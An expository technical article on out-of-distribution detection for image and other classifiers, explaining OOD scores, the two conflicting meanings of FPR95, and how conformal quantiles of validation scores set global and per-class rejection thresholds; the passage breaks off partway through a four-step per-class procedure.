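# Per-class thresholds for out-of-distribution detection: fixing the true positive rate with quantiles of validation scores

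## What does an out-of-distribution detector decide, and what is its true positive rate?

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike anything a model was trained on. It is usually applied to classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle gives one of those ten labels even to a photograph of a house number, because it has no other output. An out-of-distribution detector computes a number for each input and compares it with a cutoff to decide whether to keep the classifier's label or reject the input, for example by sending it to a person.

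An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution of the training data and belongs to one of the known classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution and typically shows an object that belongs to none of those classes. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain skin lesions but, once in a clinic, may receive images of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion.

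The classifier's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor guide to such cases. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Training explains part of this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane shares the features that tell the two animals apart. Still, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so a detector can use that difference even where the probability itself is misleading.

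### Three OOD scores

An OOD score is a number that is higher when the input looks less like the training data. Many papers use the opposite sign, so the formulas here negate their scores where necessary.

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit and written zₖ for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

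The class with the largest pₖ is the predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses that largest value, and with the sign reversed the score is

S(x) = −maxₖ pₖ(x).

A prediction with probability 0.99 scores −0.99. A hesitant one with probability 0.40 scores −0.40, which is higher and therefore less familiar.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score instead:

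S(x) = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

Here T is a positive constant called the temperature, and T = 1 is the simplest choice. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, the logits (8, 2, 1) and (4, −2, −3) both give a top probability of 0.997, but their energies are about −8 and −4. Liu and colleagues show a similar example with real images, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image received top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

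The Mahalanobis score works one layer earlier, on the features h(x) from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ, common to all classes, that describes how features spread around those means. The squared distance of an input from class k is

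dₖ(x) = (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ).

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary little. The score is the distance to the nearest class, S(x) = minₖ dₖ(x).

These scores depend on the classes to different degrees. The Mahalanobis score is the smallest of an input's distances to each class. The top softmax probability is that of the predicted class, while the energy combines all the logits and isn't tied to any one class. A detector can still use a different cutoff for each class with any of these scores, because the classifier predicts a class for every input. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) does this with the energy score, among others.

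Li and colleagues object that no such score measures whether an input is OOD. The softmax score measures doubt about which known label fits, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. An outlier can look normal on both. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the outliers. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so random guessing gives 0.5. The training task did not require features that separate cats from dogs, and no cutoff can recover a difference that the score does not contain.

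### The threshold and its errors

The cutoff, or threshold, is a number τ. The detector accepts an input when S(x) ≤ τ and rejects it when S(x) > τ. Suppose that the scores of ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the scores of OOD inputs follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and that τ = 1.645. Out of 1,000 ID and 100 OOD inputs, the detector will treat about this many each way:

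| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| OOD inputs | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, here 950/1,000 or 95%. When ID inputs count as the positive class, this is the true positive rate (TPR). The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, here 5%, and α denotes its target value. The missed detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, here 25%.

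Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. At τ = 2.5, the false alarms in the example fall from 50 to about 6, and the missed outliers rise from 25 to about 40. A high acceptance rate on ID inputs therefore doesn't show by itself that a detector is good. A detector that assigned scores at random could accept 95% of ID inputs, but it would also accept 95% of outliers.

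All these rates divide by a row total, so they do not depend on how common outliers are, but the workload of whoever reviews the rejected inputs does. In the table, 50 of the 125 rejections are false alarms. With 10 outliers instead of 100, the same detector would still raise 50 false alarms but catch only 7 or 8 outliers. Guarrera and colleagues point out that ID inputs usually make up most of the traffic, so a small rise in the false alarm rate produces many more alarms. With a million ID inputs a day, a rise of one percentage point adds 10,000 false alarms a day.

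### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

The most common single-threshold measure in this field is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, abbreviated FPR95 or FPR@95. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive, and researchers have never agreed on a convention.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts ID images as positive. Its FPR is the missed detection rate, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Liu and colleagues use the same definition. Lee and colleagues also count ID images as positive but report the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the FPR. Their improvement from 45.6% to 90.9% on one pair of datasets means that the missed detection rate fell from 54.4% to 9.1%.

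Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count OOD inputs as positive. Their threshold is the one that catches 95% of the outliers, and their FPR is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm there. To catch 95 of the 100 outliers in the example above, the cutoff has to drop from 1.645 to about −0.29, where it also rejects some 614 of the 1,000 ID inputs. One detector with one set of scores thus has two values of "FPR95":

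| | ID counts as positive | OOD counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| "95% TPR" means | 95% of ID inputs accepted | 95% of OOD inputs rejected |
| "FPR" means | OOD inputs accepted | ID inputs rejected |
| Scores that determine the cutoff | ID | OOD |
| Value in the example | 25% | 61% |

Recent papers use both conventions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID as positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets its threshold to catch 95% of anomalous scores, and it cites Liang and colleagues for the metric although their definition is the reverse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) also counts OOD as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, mixes the two. It declares OOD samples positive but defines FPR@95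 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so FPR@95 must refer to the missed detection rate here.

The meanings of other labels also depend on which class is positive. Guarrera and colleagues treat ID as positive, so they count false alarms as false negatives, where a reader used to medical tests would expect false positives. AUROC doesn't show which class is positive either, since Hendrycks and Gimpel show that its value stays the same when the two classes swap roles and the scores change sign. Before comparing two published values of FPR95, a reader has to find out which class the 95% refers to, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that do not state it. From here on, FPR95 means the missed detection rate at 95% acceptance of ID inputs.

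### The 95% in a benchmark and in deployment

To compare scores in a benchmark, researchers compute each score on a test set of ID images and a dataset of OOD images, place the cutoff where it accepts 95% of the ID images, and count the OOD images that are also accepted. Since the acceptance rate for ID images is fixed at 95%, the scores are compared by their missed detection rate, the fraction of OOD images accepted, which is reported as FPR95. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 51.0% with the softmax score and 33.0% with the energy score. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, reports FPR95 next to AUROC because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and doesn't show the performance at this particular one.

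The figure also has a sampling error. For a given cutoff, it is the proportion p of n OOD images that the detector misses, so its standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). In the example, 25 misses out of 100 give a rate of 25% with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 17% or 33%.

In deployment, by contrast, τ must be fixed before the inputs arrive, and the inputs have no label marking them as ID or OOD. The acceptance rate may turn out to be 94% or 96%, and nobody can adjust the cutoff afterwards to correct it. The threshold is therefore set from validation scores, which are the OOD scores of held-out ID inputs that were not used to train the classifier or fit the score. A network usually fits its training inputs more closely than new ones, so their scores would be too low. A cutoff based on them would also be too low, and false alarms would exceed 5%. With 1,000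 validation scores, the threshold for 95% acceptance is near the 950th in increasing order. The exact rank, and the proof that it works, come from the theory of quantiles.

Benchmarks can hide this step. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues complain that evaluations often treat each OOD dataset as a separate task with its own threshold, whereas a deployed system needs a single one. If OOD counts as positive, the cutoff has to change with each new set of outliers. A fixed score keeps the same cutoff when ID counts as positive, but the score itself may change. Liang and colleagues' method, ODIN, has two adjustable parameters, which they tuned for each OOD dataset on 1,000 held-out images from that dataset. In one of their tests, the plain softmax score accepted 99.2% of pure noise images, which is worse than random scoring, and ODIN accepted 1.0%, but an operator could tune ODIN this way only if they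 knew to expect noise.

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, noted early on that the literature seldom discussed how to choose a threshold. They pooled five OOD image sets and applied one threshold to the combined set, to imitate real use as closely as possible.

### Why ID data alone set the cutoff

One could choose τ by weighing both errors directly if one had a representative sample of future outliers, but such a sample rarely exists. Lee and colleagues assume that future outliers are hard or impossible to know in advance, as do Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, and recent measurements show how much depends on those outliers.

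In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on one strong classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and picked the best detector separately for each OOD dataset. FPR95 was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs and 65.0% on their own new set, which has 655 images from ImageNet's validation data that experts found to show objects outside the 1,000 classes. One of these images shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labeled "electric ray". Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the standard error with 655 images is below 2 points.

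No combination of classifier and usable detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had a missed detection rate below 51% on the new set. Some detectors compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of names for other things. When the researchers put the true names of the outliers on that list, which requires knowing the outliers in advance, the missed detection rate of their best model of this type fell from about 51% to 6.0%.

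Studies disagree somewhat on how much a wrong guess about the OOD data matters. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning ODIN appeared unimportant. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several newer detectors on different ready-made OOD sets and found that FPR95 could shift enough to change the detectors' ranking. The later result covers more detectors and is the safer one to plan on. Mondal and colleagues propose hiding some of the known classes, retraining the network without them, and tuning on the hidden classes as stand-in outliers.

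DeVries and Taylor also used a stand-in for OOD images when setting the threshold, namely ID validation images that the classifier gets wrong. They chose the threshold that best separates right from wrong predictions and applied it to real outliers. For three networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average of the two error rates was only modestly higher than with a threshold chosen on true OOD images, rising from 9.1–10.9% to 10.6–12.7%. But such a threshold balances two errors and doesn't fix the acceptance rate. An operator who can review at most 5% of familiar inputs needs a threshold that meets that limit, and the ID row of the table is the only one for which data exist beforehand.

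## Why does a quantile of validation scores fix the acceptance rate?

Suppose that an operator has n validation scores and wants the detector to accept a share 1 − α of future ID inputs. The operator sorts the scores in increasing order, computes

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and sets the threshold τ to the k-th smallest score. Such a value is a quantile of the list, a number that a given share of the scores does not exceed. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the product is 950.95, so τ is the 951st score. With n = 100 it is the 96th. If k comes out larger than n, no such score exists, and the only safe threshold is infinity, which accepts everything. At α = 0.05 this happens with fewer than 19 validation scores.

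The rule comes from split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method is called "split" because it uses one part of the data for training and another for setting the cutoff. It usually returns a set of plausible answers, which for a classifier contains every label whose score for the given input is at or below the cutoff. An OOD score depends only on the input, so here the method either accepts or rejects the input.

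### The proof by ranks

The score of a new ID input can be ranked together with the n validation scores, assuming for now that no two scores are equal. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution, so each of them has the same chance of being the largest, the second largest and so on. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions.

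It lies at or below τ exactly when its position is k or lower. A new score below τ has at most k − 1 validation scores beneath it, and a new score above τ has at least k. Hence

P(new score ≤ τ) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Because k is rounded up, the acceptance probability exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1). For n = 1,000, it is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. For n = 19, τ is the largest validation score, so the detector rejects a new ID input only if it scores higher than all 19 validation inputs. The probability of that is 1 in 20.

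The "+1" in the rule matters most when there are few validation scores. With 20 scores and a 95% target, the rule sets the cutoff at the 20th score, and a new input passes with probability 20/21, or 95.2%. Without the "+1", the cutoff would be the 19th score, which accepts 95% of the validation scores but passes a new input with probability only 19/21, or 90.5%. With 1,000 scores, the difference shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an equivalent reading, in which the new input is counted as a false alarm in advance and the total share of false alarms must stay within α. With n = 100 and α = 5%, four validation scores lie above τ, and the new input makes five out of 101, or 4.95%. With five validation scores above τ, the total would be six out of 101, which exceeds α. Quantile functions in statistical software often interpolate between neighbouring scores,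 so it is safer to sort the list and pick the k-th entry.

Equal scores can only raise the acceptance rate. For example, a crude score might be 1 for 8% of ID inputs and 0 for the rest. With a large validation set, more than 5% of the scores will almost certainly be 1, so τ is 1. The detector then accepts every input, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the detector useless. Breaking ties at random, in the same way for validation scores and new scores, removes the excess.

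### The same rule as a p-value

Many authors describe the test with a p-value instead of a threshold. For an input x it is

p(x) = (1 + number of validation scores ≥ S(x)) / (n + 1),

and the detector rejects x when p(x) ≤ α. If 20 of 1,000 validation scores are at least as high as that of the new input, p is 21/1,001, or about 0.021, and the detector rejects the input. The decisions are identical to those of the threshold. A score at or below the 951st has at least 50 validation scores at or above it, so p is at least 51/1,001, just over 0.05. A score above the 951st has at most 49, so p is at most 50/1,001, just under 0.05.

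The p-value has the same meaning for every OOD score, whereas an energy of −7 and a Mahalanobis distance of 40 are not comparable. With n validation scores, the p-value is at least 1/(n + 1), however strange the input.

The sign convention for scores matters here too. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) treats low scores as signs of an outlier, so its formula counts the validation scores at or below the new one. Novello and colleagues use the same inequality although their scores are high for outliers, so their formula as printed would give the most unusual inputs the largest p-values.

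### What the proof requires

The validation inputs and the new ID input must be exchangeable. They are if they are drawn independently from one distribution, or if a fixed archive of images is split at random. If new cameras or different weather change what ID inputs look like, the proof no longer applies.

The score must also be fixed without using the validation data, though it can depend on the training data in any way. Training inputs cannot serve as validation data, because their scores are not exchangeable with the score of a new input.

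A less obvious violation is to choose among several scores using the same validation data that sets the threshold. Suppose an operator tries three unrelated scores on a common scale and keeps the one with the lowest cutoff, hoping to catch the most outliers. With 100 validation inputs, the average acceptance rate falls from 95% to about 93%, because the operator has picked the cutoff that was lowest by chance. Choosing the score on separate data avoids the problem.

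The proof holds for any score, even random numbers. The softmax probabilities do not have to be calibrated, so predictions with probability 0.9 need not be right 90% of the time. Only the order of the scores matters, so replacing every score by its logarithm, or by any other increasing function, leaves all decisions unchanged.

The rule also doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. A common alternative sets the cutoff at the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, which accepts 95% of ID inputs if their scores are normally distributed. If the scores are exponentially distributed, with a long upper tail, the same formula accepts only 92.9%. The quantile rule accepts 95% in both cases.

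### The acceptance rate of one particular threshold

The probability in the proof is an average over random draws of both the new input and the validation set. But an operator draws one validation set, computes one threshold and applies it to perhaps millions of inputs. If the validation scores happen to be low, the threshold is too low for every input.

A guarantee on the average acceptance rate does not limit how much the rate varies from one validation set to another. A procedure could meet the guarantee with a threshold that accepts every ID input for 95% of validation sets and none for the other 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a case close to this extreme for full conformal prediction, a variant that retrains the model with each new input instead of holding data out. With a score designed for the purpose, the acceptance rate is zero with a probability that approaches α as the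 dataset grows.

For the split method, the variation follows a known law. Let F(s) be the share of all ID inputs with a score of at most s, and suppose that F is continuous. The acceptance rate of the threshold in hand is then A = F(τ). Applying F to each validation score turns it into a number between 0 and 1, namely its true percentile among ID inputs. These percentiles are uniformly distributed, since an ID input has a 30% chance of being in the lowest 30%, and likewise for any other share. F also preserves order. So A is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, and it follows the distribution

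A ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

whose density is proportional to aᵏ⁻¹(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the proof by ranks, and its variance is k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)). Nothing about the score remains in the formula, so the law is the same for softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores. When scores can tie, A tends to be higher than the law predicts.

At α = 0.05, the law gives these values:

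| Validation scores | Rank k | Standard deviation of A | Chance that A is below 95% | Chance that A is below 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 2.1 points | 44% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 951 | 0.7 points | 48% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,501 | 0.2 points | 49% | under 0.01% |

Close to half of all validation sets produce a threshold that misses the 95% target. A larger set makes the shortfall smaller but hardly changes how often it occurs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simpler formula, exp(−2nΔ²), as an upper bound on the chance of missing the target by Δ or more with n validation scores. This bound is too loose for planning. With 1,000 scores, it puts the chance of missing by one percentage point or more at 82%, while the exact value is 8%.

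A spread of 0.7 percentage points is small relative to an acceptance rate of 95%, but it is 14% of a false alarm rate of 5%. Bates and colleagues note that this relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα) for n validation scores and a target false alarm rate of α, so a stricter target needs more data to keep the same relative spread. With 1,600 validation scores and a target of 1%, the true false alarm rate still has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

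Novello and colleagues checked the law on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs with about 530,000 extra images. They divided these into 53 validation sets of 10,000 images, computed a threshold from each set for a target false alarm rate of 10%, and measured the actual rate on the more than 520,000 remaining images. For this target, the law predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the error from measuring each rate on so many images is only about 0.04 points. The 53 rates scattered around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had parameters very close to the predicted ones. Because the validation and test images came from the same collection, the experiment confirms the mathematics where its assumptions hold, but does not test whether deployed inputs resemble the validation set.

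### Choosing a higher rank for more confidence

The distinction between the two guarantees predates machine learning. In a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan distinguished intervals that contain a given share of a population on average from intervals that contain at least that share in a stated proportion of repeated samples.

A high-confidence guarantee for a threshold has the form

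P(A ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky validation set. To satisfy it, the operator takes a higher rank k. Let q be the true cutoff that accepts exactly 1 − α of ID inputs. The threshold is too low when τ < q, which happens when at most n − k validation scores lie above q. Each validation score lies above q with probability α, independently of the others, so the number above q follows a binomial distribution. The operator therefore needs the smallest k for which

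P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k) ≤ δ.

With 1,000 validation scores, 95% acceptance with 95% confidence requires setting the threshold at the 962nd score instead of the 951st, which raises the average acceptance rate to 96.1%. With 100 scores, the threshold is the 99th score instead of the 96th, and the average is 98.0%. With 10,000 scores, it is the 9,537th instead of the 9,501st, and the average is 95.4%.

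A higher acceptance rate also raises the missed detection rate. In the earlier example, with ID scores centred on 0 and OOD scores centred on 3, a threshold at 95% acceptance misses 25% of outliers. The missed share rises to 27% at 96.1% acceptance and 32% at 98.0%. A small validation set therefore leads to more missed outliers, because the operator has to leave a wider margin for chance variation in the validation scores.

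The same formula gives the smallest usable validation set. At the highest rank, k = n, τ is the largest validation score. This threshold is too low only if all n scores lie below q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.05, this is 5.1% with 58 scores and 4.8% with 59, so 59 examples are the fewest that give 95% acceptance with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing 95% acceptance only on average takes 19 examples, while 99% acceptance with 95% confidence takes 299. A threshold at the largest of 59 scores depends entirely on one input, so a single mislabelled image could push it far too high. Allowing one validation score above the threshold raises the minimum for 95% acceptance with 95% confidence to 93. Classes with fewer than 59 examples need other methods, and with many classes some thresholds will be too low by chance even at 95% confidence.

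Calculations of this kind go back to 1941, when the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out sample sizes for tolerance limits. A tolerance limit is a bound computed from a sample so that a stated share of the population falls within it. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk related Wilks's result to the split method, which he called "inductive". Once training has fixed the score, the method applies Wilks's limit to the validation scores. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) builds on this idea to derive the Beta law, including for tied scores.

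The high-confidence guarantee requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. Suppose only 20 images exist and an operator picks 19 at random for validation. All 20 scores are exchangeable, and the remaining image passes with probability 19/20. But once the 19 are known, so is the remaining image, and its probability of acceptance is either 0 or 1. Whichever rank among the 19 scores sets the threshold, some selection of 19 leaves out an image that the detector rejects.

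### p-values that hold for one validation set

Raising k protects a single value of α that the operator has chosen in advance. Someone who looks at the p-values first and then decides where to draw the line, or who feeds them into a further statistical procedure, needs protection at every level at once. Bates and colleagues therefore constructed calibration-conditional p-values ("calibration set" is their term for the validation set). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, these p-values satisfy

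P(p(x) ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1

when x is a new ID input and the validation set stays fixed.

The construction adjusts the ordinary p-values, which can only take the values i/(n + 1). For a fixed validation set, the probability that an ID input gets a p-value of i/(n + 1) or less is the share of ID inputs that score above the i-th highest validation score. Across random draws of the validation set, this share is distributed like the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers. Bates and colleagues find numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest uniform number is below bᵢ for every i. They replace the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

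Several sets of bounds have this property, but they differ in how much they raise the p-values. The best known, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, adds the same amount to nearly every p-value. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 this is about 0.039, so a detector with α = 0.05 would reject only inputs with an ordinary p-value of about 0.011 or less. A bound based on the generalised Simes inequality is much tighter for small p-values, the ones that lead to rejections. It raises an ordinary p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377.

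The choice matters even for a detector with one fixed level. With 1,000 validation scores, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the average false alarm rates come out as follows:

| Method | Rank of the threshold | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average guarantee | 951 | 5.0% |
| High confidence at α = 0.05 only | 960 | 4.1% |
| High confidence at all levels, Simes bound | 968 | 3.3% |

An operator who will only ever use one level does better with the higher rank, because protecting the other levels means accepting more outliers without any benefit. The Simes bound also stays looser than necessary for single tests as n grows. Bates and colleagues prefer a bound they compute by simulation. It is about as tight as the Simes bound for the smallest p-values and approaches the nominal level with more data.

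Protection at all levels becomes useful when an operator tests many inputs together. Their p-values all depend on the same validation set, so one unlucky draw of that set distorts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues use Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, to test whether a batch contains any outliers. The method assumes that the p-values are independent. When the batch and the validation set are both large and the batch is three times the size of the validation set, a test meant to raise a false alarm for 5% of clean batches raises one for about 20.5%.

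They also measured how much the adjustment reduces detection on real data, this time controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of ID inputs among the rejected ones (40% in the earlier example). On a set of credit card transactions with a target of 20%, ordinary p-values gave a rate of 19.1% on average, but at least 22.8% in the worst tenth of data splits. The adjusted p-values lowered the 22.8% to 20.2%, but the share of frauds found also fell, from 67.9% to 61.1%. The loss of detection varied greatly between datasets. On Shuttle, detection hardly changed, from 98.1% to 98.0%, while on Digits it fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. With the adjusted p-values, outliers that score far above all validation data are still detected, but borderline ones are missed.

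Novello and colleagues applied the adjustment to OOD benchmarks to correct the false alarm rates used to compute the AUROC. At δ = 0.01, the correction lowered the AUROC of most detectors by one to two points. For the softmax score on CIFAR-10 with similar-looking outliers, the AUROC fell from 87.7% to 86.6%. They point out that new methods often lead such benchmarks by a fraction of a point, which is less than this allowance for chance.

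The Python package nonconform, described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), offers both kinds of guarantee. The user can choose ordinary or calibration-conditional p-values and set δ directly. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead leaves the p-values unchanged and gives an upper bound on the share of false alarms among the rejected inputs. The bound holds for all cutoffs simultaneously, so operators can pick the cutoff after seeing the results.

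## Why give each class its own threshold?

The quantile rule fixes the acceptance rate for all ID inputs taken together, but that rate can divide very unevenly among the classes. Let πⱼ be the share of ID inputs that belong to class j, and let Fⱼ(τ) be the acceptance rate within that class, meaning the share of its inputs that score at most τ. With K classes, the overall rate is a weighted average, and the single threshold solves

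π₁F₁(τ) + π₂F₂(τ) + … + π_K F_K(τ) = 1 − α.

A single threshold is one number, so it can satisfy this one equation but not a separate equation for each class. Suppose that 80% of ID inputs belong to class A, whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 20% belong to class B, whose scores have the same spread but a mean of 1. A threshold of 2.0 accepts 95% overall, and 1,000 ID inputs divide like this:

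| | Inputs | False alarms | Acceptance rate | Threshold for 95% in this class alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 800 | 18 | 97.7% | 1.645 |
| Class B | 200 | 32 | 84.1% | 2.645 |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 95.0% | |

Class B accounts for a fifth of the inputs but almost two thirds of the false alarms. A high average score usually causes this, but a wide spread of scores has the same effect. If class B's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold would still reject 15.9% of its inputs.

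Fixing the average false alarm rate at α limits the rate for a common class, but not for a rare one. A class with share πⱼ can have a false alarm rate of at most α/πⱼ. With ten equally common classes and α = 5%, one class can have a rate of 50%. With 20 or more such classes, the detector could reject every input from one class and still accept 95% overall. With 1,000, it could reject every input from 50 of them. Vovk gives a simpler example in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. If a method errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, both groups can object to a stated error rate of 5%.

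Real classifiers show such differences. Guarrera and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 network from Liu and colleagues' energy experiments and plotted the largest logit separately for each predicted class. The distributions differed, so one cutoff rejected very different shares of each class. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies an OOD detector to tissue images with healthy regions and several known types of anomaly. A cutoff that accepts 99% of all scores rejects almost no healthy tissue but a significant fraction of the known anomalies, which are the important classes.

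The way a score is trained can cause the inequality. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes a space launcher monitor whose OOD score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Known faults are ID because the monitor has a classifier for them, but the autoencoder is trained only on fault-free data and restores them less well. For the chosen design, a random stretch of faulty data has a higher error than a random stretch of normal data about 75% of the time. A single threshold will therefore tend to reject known faults more often than normal operation.

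### Earlier uses of class-specific cutoffs

Class-specific cutoffs are older than OOD detection and come from work on the reject option, which lets a classifier decline inputs it would probably get wrong. In 1970, C. K. Chow proved that a single threshold on the top class probability gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, provided the probabilities are exactly right.

In *Automatic determination of reject thresholds in classifiers employing discriminant functions*, Yau and Manry (1992) noted that error and reject rates can vary widely between classes under such a threshold. Their algorithm searches for a separate threshold for each class that brings the rates close to chosen values. This is nearly the same as fixing the acceptance rate in every class.

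In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) used per-class thresholds to raise accuracy rather than to equalize rates. They note that estimated probabilities contain errors. If a classifier overstates the probability of class 1 near the boundary with class 2, it accepts inputs there that it should reject, so class 1 needs a stricter threshold. Class 2, whose probability the classifier understates, needs a more lenient one, so no single threshold can correct both errors.

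They tested this on 10,944 pixels from satellite-style optical and radar images of English farmland, in five classes such as carrots and bare soil. With class-specific thresholds, both classifiers were more accurate than with Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data. The search can also choose equal thresholds, so the best class-specific set cannot do worse than a single threshold on that data. Part of the gain may therefore disappear on new data.

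*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) brought per-class cutoffs to text classification with unknown topics. Its network computes a separate probability for each known class and rejects a document if every probability is below the cutoff for its class. To set a cutoff, *DOC* fits a bell curve centred on 1 to the probabilities that training documents receive for their own class. The cutoff is three standard deviations below 1, or 0.5 if that is higher. A class whose probabilities are more spread out therefore gets a lower cutoff.

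Conformal prediction can set per-class cutoffs without assuming a bell curve. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, explains that the ordinary method does not guarantee its error rate within each category, but Mondrian conformal prediction does. The Mondrian method divides examples into categories and compares a new example only with validation examples from its own category. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the categories can depend on the input, its label or both.

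For a detector, this means applying the quantile rule once per class. If class j has nⱼ validation scores, the threshold τⱼ is the score at rank

kⱼ = ⌈(nⱼ + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in that class. The proof by ranks carries over. Once it is known which inputs belong to class j, their scores are still exchangeable, so a new score from this class is equally likely to take any of the nⱼ + 1 positions. Without ties,

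P(accept | class j) = kⱼ/(nⱼ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The rule that assigns inputs to categories can depend on the training data, but it must be fixed before the validation data are used. Ｇrouping inputs by a trained classifier's predicted class meets this condition. If the guarantee holds in every class, it also holds for all classes together, whatever their frequencies.

The proof still holds if α differs between classes. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where losing a genuine email usually does more harm than letting spam through. Similarly, the operator of an OOD detector could accept 99% of inputs in a class where false alarms do more harm and 90% in another.

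### The scheme of Guarrera and colleagues

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Data*, another version of the paper cited above, apply per-class cutoffs to detectors that already exist. The classifier and the score stay as they are. For a target of 95%, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every validation input and record the predicted class and the OOD score.
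2. Group the scores by predicted class.
3. In each group, find the 95% quantile and store it as the threshold τⱼ of that class.
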